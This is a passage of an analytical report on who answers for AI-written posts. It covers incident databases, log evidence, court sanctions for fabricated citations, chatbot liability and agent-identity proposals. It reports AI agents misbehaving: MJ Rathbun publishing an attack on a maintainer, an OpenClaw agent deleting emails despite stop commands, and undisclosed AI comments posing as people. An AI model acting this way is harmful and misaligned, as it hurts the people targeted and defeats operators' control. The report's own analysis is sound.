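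In this case Shambaugh, the supposed speaker, read the article and objected within days. If he had not, later readers would have mistaken a model's sentences for a witness's account. The retraction notice also caused confusion. It said only that the story "did not meet our standards", and Shambaugh reports that some people took this to mean the attack had not happened as described.

AI messages can also distort data about what people do. From September 2024, unknown operators used a program called AkiraBot and an OpenAI model to write tailored advertising and send it through the contact forms and chat boxes on small businesses' websites. The security team SentinelLabs estimated that the program targeted more than 400,000 sites and reached at least 80,000, according to the AI Incident Database's *Unknown malicious actors* page. A business that counted these messages as enquiries would have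 overestimated the public's interest in its products.

The AI-written comments that a University of Zurich team posted on r/changemyview create a similar problem for researchers who use the forum to study how people argue. These comments made up at most about 0.2% of the forum's daily comments, too few to change most averages. But the Zurich team disclosed its experiment, and nobody knows how many others have posted AI comments without disclosing it.

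Incident collections are likely to over-represent agents that say they are AI. MJ Rathbun identified itself as an AI agent, which is why its attack became an AI story. The same post under an ordinary name would have looked like the work of an angry programmer. So a count of known agent incidents understates the number of incidents and how widely people use agents. It may also make agents look more candid than they are, since it leaves out those that pass as people.

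### What incident databases record

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, defines an incident as an "alleged" harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. Its editors can therefore list a disputed case without deciding who is right. McGregor (2026) explains in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* that words such as "accident" and "malfunction" were unsuitable names because they leave out intended harm.

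Each entry in the AI Incident Database lists the system's developer, its deployer, whoever was harmed and the systems implicated. The database's guide for editors defines a deployer as the person or organisation that selected, operated or authorised the system. This definition is broader than the EU's and includes hobbyists. None of the four fields records how closely a person directed the system.

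*Incident 1373*, the AI Incident Database's matplotlib entry, shows how poorly the database's fields work when the operator is unknown. It lists two deployers, "Unknown deployer of MJ Rathbun" and MJ Rathbun, the agent itself, which also appears among the implicated systems. Under the guide's definition an agent cannot be a deployer, so anyone who counts incidents by deployer will find an AI listed as its own deployer. The summary also refers to the closure of "his GitHub pull request", which wrongly implies that the rejected code was Shambaugh's.

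Four of the six reports cited in the entry are Shambaugh's own posts and another is Ars Technica's retraction notice, so the six are not independent sources. The operator's statement is available through the fourth post, but the summary still relies on Shambaugh's account in describing the attacker as an "autonomous AI coding agent" and does not mention that the operator came forward.

The fields are more informative when someone has claimed the agent. For example, an OpenClaw agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, despite commands to stop. The AI Incident Database lists her as both the deployer and the person harmed, so readers can tell she was running the agent herself. When the database instead lists "Unknown malicious actors", it attributes a motive to people nobody has identified.

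Some additional classification schemes record uncertainty. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) describes one that marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential" and keeps the annotator's reasons. When the paper was written, the scheme covered 188 of more than 750 incidents. It is meant to explain technical failures, so it would not record whether an operator ordered an attack.

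MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* covers the whole database. A language model classifies each incident by cause, including whether the harm was intentional, and the tracker gives a confidence rating. According to MIT, the share of intentional incidents has been rising. That trend is useful where intent is obvious, as in most fraud. It is much less reliable for agents, because no model can recover an operator's private message from a press report that omits it. The matplotlib attack could reasonably count as intentional based on the agent's plan or unintentional based on the operator's.

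The OECD's incident monitor has the same weakness because it also finds incidents through news articles, as Ezell and colleagues explain. The OECD's definition covers harm from an AI system's use as well as from a malfunction. The matplotlib case could therefore qualify whether or not the operator ordered the attack, provided it caused a harm on the OECD's list, such as a violation of someone's rights. This definition is sensible for deciding what to include, but a total based on it cannot show how often agents act without orders. The monitor's AI-generated summaries can also introduce mistakes, as in its entry on the Lena Brandt case.

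Even without better evidence, databases could reduce these errors by recording authorship, operator and human direction separately. An entry for the matplotlib case could mark AI authorship of the text as well supported, the operator as anonymous and the degree of human direction as disputed. Researchers could then leave the case out of a count of autonomous attacks but keep it in a count of harmful AI-written posts.

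### The evidence that would settle a dispute

Four kinds of record could answer most of the open questions about MJ Rathbun:

| Record | What it could show | Who holds it | When outsiders can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System logs, including the operator's messages | Whether the operator ordered or approved the attack | The operator, and each model's provider for a limited time | If the operator publishes them or a provider shares them with investigators |
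| The dated history of SOUL.md | Whether the operator or the agent wrote the combative lines | The operator | If the operator shares it |
| Tool records | What the agent looked up, and which program uploaded the post | The operator, and partly GitHub | GitHub's public activity at any time, the rest on request |
| Account ownership | Who controlled the agent's accounts | The platforms | If the owner proves it, or a platform discloses it |

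The messages from the hours between the closed request and the attack matter most, because GitHub's public record shows that MJ Rathbun published an attack but not whether somebody asked for one. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) makes a related point about tests of AI agents. A record of an agent's actions is enough to show what it can do, but judging whether it cheated also requires its full instructions.

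Logs can also contain the model's reasoning, the text it generates while working out what to do. A plan to shame a maintainer might appear there before the agent posts anything in public. Ezell and colleagues caution that this text does not always reflect what actually produced the model's output. Complete logs could therefore establish that the operator never ordered an attack and still leave it unclear why the agent made one.

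Ownership of an agent is easier to prove than the owner's account of what it did. Shambaugh asked anyone claiming the agent to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of its accounts, which only somebody with access could do. The person who came forward showed that they could publish on the agent's blog, which proves that they controlled the blog but not that their account of the attack is true.

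Providers do not keep logs indefinitely. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its rules. Some approved business customers can arrange for Anthropic to store nothing. Under the 30-day rule, logs of an attack on 11 February would have been deleted by the middle of March unless someone had asked the company to keep them. The operator in this case used several providers, which would have scattered the evidence among them, and a model running on the operator's own computer would have left no logs with any provider.

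Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep complete logs for an initial period, extend that period when an investigation begins, and include redacted logs in incident reports. They would also give investigators secure access to the model so they could try to reproduce the incident. This approach would protect the privacy of users whose conversations appear in the logs, but the public would still depend on what investigators chose to release. Requirements to report incidents are only beginning to appear. The EU requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but those reports go to the authorities. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that no system for reporting such harms was yet in wide use.

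Paeth and colleagues point out that mandatory reporting would not recover everything either, because logs can be incomplete and people can destroy them. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete MJ Rathbun's account so that the public part of the record would survive. The rest was on the operator's virtual machine, and only the operator knows whether it still exists.

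## Who answers for a post when its author is disputed?

A lawyer who signs a court filing answers for every citation in it, including any that a colleague or an AI made up. A court can therefore punish the lawyer for a false filing without establishing who wrote it. Forums rarely have anyone who is accountable in this way, because the person behind an account may be anonymous and may never have read the post.

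### What a signature does

In US federal trial courts, Rule 11 of the civil procedure rules requires a lawyer, or a party without one, to sign each filing. The signer certifies that they have made reasonable inquiries and that the legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. A signer who cites a nonexistent case has broken that promise, whoever invented the case. In February 2026, a Kansas judge sanctioned several patent lawyers for signing filings that contained fabricated legal authority, according to Bloomberg Law's *Patent Lawyers Sanctioned for AI-Made Errors in Overstock Suit* (2026).

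Appeal courts reach the same result under other rules. In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), the Sixth Circuit found more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations in briefs by two Tennessee lawyers. It ordered the lawyers to say who had written the briefs, whether they had used generative AI and how they had checked the citations. The lawyers called the order void and answered none of these questions. The court fined them $15,000 each and made them pay the other side's legal fees and twice its costs.

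LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) reports that the judges never expressly found that AI had produced the citations. They did not need to, because a lawyer must read and verify every case cited in a brief, whatever its source. In a footnote, the judges explain that ghostwriting is a concern mainly because the true author escapes liability. Holding the signer responsible removes most of that concern. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1447* nevertheless lists the case as an AI incident. The database's incident count would be wrong if no AI was involved, though the sanctions would still be sound.

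Where the words came from can still affect the penalty. In the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), an immigration lawyer filed a brief citing two nonexistent cases. An unlicensed law graduate had written it, and no licensed lawyer had read the cases. The lawyer blamed typing errors, and a colleague repeatedly told the judges that nobody had used AI. Both later conceded that AI was probably responsible. The court said it was not punishing them for using AI, but it fined each $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months. It added that a prompt admission might have led to a lighter penalty.

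Judges vary widely in severity. In June 2026 a Mississippi judge removed all four lawyers from a case because both sides had cited invented authorities (Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*). The Seventh Circuit only reminded a lawyer to take care, over the objection of a judge who wanted sanctions (UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*). A Delaware magistrate found three lawyers in breach but spared one who had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility anyway (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).

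### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data. That is about three times the worldwide count of 712 that Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported in December 2025. Langham (2026) reports 11 US cases in 2023, 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025 and another 668 by late July 2026. A separate British list reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

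These are counts of decisions, many of which ended in a warning. Charlotin includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed, and cannot include fake citations that nobody noticed. Vaquill AI found that 116 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers record a professional sanction. The AI tool is listed as "Implied" or "Unidentified" in 466 of the 587 entries (79%). Courts could deal with these filings without knowing which system, if any, had produced the false material.

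A false citation is also unusually easy to prove, since anyone can look up the case. Forum posters make no promise to check their facts, and many of their claims concern private experiences that strangers cannot verify. Even in court, the duty to check matters less to people with no licence to lose. People representing themselves account for 885 of the US entries, more than lawyers do.

### Companies and their chatbots

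Companies have tried to avoid responsibility for a chatbot's statements by treating it as separate from themselves. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Another page on the site contradicted this. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for a refund, which the airline refused.

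In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

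The decision did not make Air Canada liable for every mistake by its chatbot. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that the advice was misleading and careless, and that relying on it had cost money. Business Law Today notes that the decision came from a tribunal, not a court, so other judges need not follow it. Nobody disputed that Air Canada ran the chatbot, which was on its own website. If an unlabelled agent posted on someone else's forum, a victim would first have to connect the agent to its operator.

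California has since limited a related defence by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (California Civil Code, section 1714.46). Unlike most of the disclosure laws, this applies to hobbyists as well as companies.

The statute removes one defence without creating a new ground for suing. The California Senate Judiciary Committee discussed the bill alongside the state's ordinary negligence rule, which makes people liable for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care. Defendants may still contest causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was partly at fault. An operator therefore cannot escape liability by arguing that the agent acted on its own, but can still argue that no reasonable person would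 have expected what it did. The two arguments may differ little in practice, because an agent's independence often makes its behaviour hard to foresee. No published ruling appears to have applied the statute yet, so it is unclear how judges will distinguish them.

Developers may also argue that people who use AI accept its risks. Chamberlain (2026), in *Risks Not Assumed*, opposes extending that defence to AI. The defence would be especially weak against someone whom an agent attacks on a forum, since that person never chose to use the agent.

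### An anonymous agent's false accusation

Suppose an account called codewren posts on a US forum that Ana Ruiz, a volunteer programmer in California, stole money from her employer. The accusation is false. An AI agent wrote it, as in the matplotlib case, and its operator is anonymous. Ruiz can ask several parties for help, but each may be unable or unwilling to give it:

| Whom Ruiz asks | What she may get | What can go wrong |
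|---|---|---|
| The forum | Removal of the post, and the account's email and IP addresses | It may refuse removal, and the account details may be false |
| The internet or hosting company behind the IP address | A customer's name and payment details | The operator used a VPN, or the company has deleted its records |
| The model's provider | The operator's instructions and account details | Ruiz does not know which model it was, or the logs have expired |
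| The court | Damages, and an order against the operator | She cannot name the operator, or cannot prove fault |

Ruiz could start by reporting the post. Under Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, the forum is generally not liable for what its users post, so it may leave the accusation up. She can then sue the unknown operator as "John Doe" and ask the court to subpoena the forum for the account's details. Many US courts follow the 2001 New Jersey ruling *Dendrite v. Doe*, which first requires the plaintiff to try to notify the poster and to produce evidence for the claim. These requirements protect anonymous critics from companies that sue only to unmask them, but if an AI agent runs the account, the notice may reach only the software.

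An IP address usually leads to another company, which may require a second subpoena. If the agent runs on a rented server, the hosting company may have a payment card on file. But Ruiz can identify the operator only if every step succeeds. If the forum's records, the hosting company's records and the payment details each have an independent 70% chance of being usable, that will happen about 34% of the time (0.7³).

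The model's provider may have better evidence, but Ruiz has to know which provider to ask. A watermark might show whose model produced the text, but not which customer used it. She also has to act before the provider deletes its logs. If it deletes them after 30 days and she discovers the post after three weeks, she has nine days left. She can ask the company to keep the logs, but a US company that is not a party to the lawsuit usually has no duty to do so until it receives a subpoena.

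Ruiz could also try suing the provider. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement, and a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It did so partly because ChatGPT displayed warnings about errors and the journalist did not believe the claim. People reading codewren's post would see no such warnings, so that reasoning would help the provider less. But the provider could reply that it only supplied a general tool, and that the operator chose to let the tool publish accusations.

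If Ruiz finds the operator and sues for defamation in the US as a private person, she will generally have to prove at least negligence. Instructions to be combative and publish without asking would be good evidence of that, and AB 316 would stop the operator from simply blaming the agent. If the court considered her a public figure, she would have a much harder case, because she would have to prove that the operator knew the accusation was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. An operator who never read the post would have had no belief about whether it was true, so she would have to persuade the court that letting an agent publish unread accusations was itself reckless.

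English law offers a faster route to removal. Under the Defamation Act 2013, a website can defend itself against a claim over a user's post, but if the claimant cannot identify the poster, the website must follow a set procedure to keep this defence. It must forward the complaint to the poster, who has five days to answer. Posters who want to keep the post up must give the website their name and postal address. If they do not reply, or the details are obviously false, the website must remove the post to keep its defence. An agent could answer the email, but it would need to give a believable name and postal address. Ruiz would get no damages this way, but the website would remove the accusation without anyone having to prove who wrote it.

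### Two ways to deny

People can exploit uncertainty about AI by blaming AI for words they wrote themselves, or by dismissing real evidence as AI-generated. Law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit of the second tactic the "liar's dividend". As the public learns how convincing fakes can be, liars find it easier to cast doubt on real recordings.

In September 2024 CNN reported that Mark Robinson, who was running for governor of North Carolina, had written racist and sexual comments on a pornography site's message board between 2008 and 2012. Its reporters matched the account to him through his name, an email address he used and details of his life. Robinson denied writing the comments and suggested that someone had used AI to fabricate them. A forger would have had to insert them into site records dating from years before such tools existed. Robinson sued CNN but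 dropped the case in January 2025, so no court ruled on who wrote the comments.

The liar's dividend has appeared in court as well as in politics. In 2023 the family of a man who died in a Tesla wanted to question Elon Musk about recorded statements on the car's self-driving abilities. Tesla's lawyers would not confirm that the recordings were genuine, saying that Musk was a frequent target of deepfakes. The judge called the argument "deeply troubling", because it would let famous people avoid responsibility for anything they had said on camera. In September 2025 President Trump said that a video of someone throwing a bag from a White House window was probably AI, although his staff had already said it showed maintenance work. He added that if something really bad happened, he might have to "just blame AI".

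Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether such claims work in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024). In five experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned of real scandals involving politicians, and some then read a statement in which the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation. For scandals reported in text, the denial increased support for the politician, and did so more than an apology or silence. It had little effect when participants saw a video, but the experiments predate today's video generators, so people may now be readier to doubt a video. Forum posts are text, like the scandal reports for which denial worked.

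Warnings about fakes can have a similar effect even if nobody is lying. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) found that telling people about deepfakes made them more likely to disbelieve genuine political videos but did not make them better at recognising fake ones.

There is less research on blaming an AI. In *AI as a Moral Crumple Zone*, Hohenstein and Jung (2020) had people chat through an app that could suggest replies. When conversations went badly, participants assigned the AI some of the responsibility they would otherwise have given their partner. These participants knew an AI was involved, whereas someone who invents an AI's role afterward has to be believed. The experiment therefore suggests only that the excuse can reduce blame once people accept it.

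Lawyers have often had the opposite incentive, to deny using AI. A Colorado lawyer falsely blamed an intern for citations that ChatGPT had invented, according to Vaquill AI, and Charlotin records a New York lawyer who blamed computer viruses. People tend to deny using AI when admitting it would embarrass them, but say they used it when they would be more embarrassed to have written the words themselves.

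If account holders answer for whatever they post, they gain nothing by blaming an AI. The rule does not help against the liar's dividend, because someone who says "that screenshot is fake" is denying that the account posted the words. To rebut this, the accuser needs the platform's record of the post or an archived copy from an independent site.

### Proposals to tie an agent to a responsible party

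Several researchers want agents to carry identifiers. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier that others can look up. The record could include the system's developer, any certifications and its past incidents. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* by South, Marro and colleagues (2025) proposes also identifying the agent's user, building on the protocols that let people log in to one website through an account on another. A trusted service would issue one digital token for the user, one for the agent and a third stating what the user has allowed the agent to do. A forum could check all three before accepting a post.

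Websites can already check signatures from some agents. Under a proposed standard called Web Bot Auth, the company that runs an agent publishes a public key on its website. The agent signs each request to another site with the matching private key, and that site uses the public key to verify the signature. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, set up a working group on this in 2025. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests since it launched that July. In February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, began consulting on how organisations could apply existing identity standards to their agents.

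Such a signature would show Ruiz which company ran the agent, and therefore which provider to ask, but she would still need a subpoena to learn the customer's name. An agent running through OpenClaw on somebody's own computer would probably send no signature, and a forum that blocked all unsigned requests would also block ordinary people.

Registering the operators of AI agents would create a record of who runs each one. An operator would give their name to a registry or platform, receive an identifier for the agent, and appear in public only under that identifier. A court could order the registry to reveal the name. Existing schemes, such as China's identity checks and Reddit's registration of automated accounts, mostly register accounts rather than the operators behind them. Probably few operators would register voluntarily, since only a small share of the agents listed on Moltbook were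 human-verified.

Under the third proposal, providers would keep logs longer and release them under legal process. Courts can already order this in individual cases. In May 2025, the judge in The New York Times's copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, and the duty lasted until September. OpenAI objected that the order overrode the choices of users who had deleted their chats. A permanent duty would override that choice for all users so that a few victims could trace an attacker.

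The most serious objection to all of this is the loss of anonymity. Someone who uses an agent to publish evidence of an employer's crimes has the same reason to fear exposure as someone who types the post themselves. A registry that reveals names only under a court order protects that person from the public, but not from a hostile government or a data leak. In 2025 Discord, a chat platform, said that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents through a supplier. A test like *Dendrite*'s would limit what courts could order but would not protect against hackers.

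Cost is a smaller problem for large providers than for hobbyists and small forums, which would have to check tokens and answer legal requests. Evasion is a bigger problem than cost. People planning to defame someone can run an open-weight model, steal a registered agent's key or pay someone else to register. Identifiers would therefore work best for careless operators, who don't plan the harm their agents cause and so have no reason to hide beforehand. The operator in the matplotlib case was, by their own account, one of these.

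### Should responsibility wait for attribution?

When the account holder can be identified, the better default is to hold them responsible for a false or abusive post, no matter who or what wrote it. A forum that suspends an account for defamation does not need an AI-text detector, so it does not risk wrongly accusing an honest writer of using AI. The rule also gives people a reason to read what their AI agents write.

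Holding account holders responsible for every post would be unfair without exceptions. Before Moltbook fixed its database, strangers could post as any agent on the site, and the agent's owner could not have stopped them. Account holders should therefore escape responsibility if they can show that somebody else had taken over the account. The platform holds most of the relevant evidence, such as login times and locations, so it would have to share those records with them.

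Holding the poster responsible, whoever wrote the text, is not enough to enforce a ban on AI comments or a rule requiring labels on them, because those rules depend on whether AI produced the text. The Zurich researchers' accounts would have misled r/changemyview even if a named researcher had taken full responsibility for each comment, because readers would still have believed that an invented trauma counsellor was real.

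The EU's labelling rule for public-interest text combines the two approaches by exempting text that has undergone human review under someone's editorial responsibility. Barnes & Thornburg, a US law firm, advises companies to document that review, because an informal one is hard to prove later. With these records, a company can show who took responsibility for the text without having to prove how much of it a model wrote.

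Courts could also give operators a reason to keep logs, even if no law required them to register. In *Moffatt*, the Civil Resolution Tribunal had to decide what the bereavement fare would have been. Air Canada was best placed to know but offered no evidence, so the tribunal inferred that the airline had nothing to contradict Moffatt's figure. Similarly, if an operator claims that an agent acted unpredictably, or that a stranger had its key, but withholds the logs without a good explanation, a court could infer that the logs would not support the claim.

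This doesn't help when nobody can find the operator. The forum can still remove codewren's post and suspend the account, because it needs only the account's name, but Ruiz would have nobody to sue.
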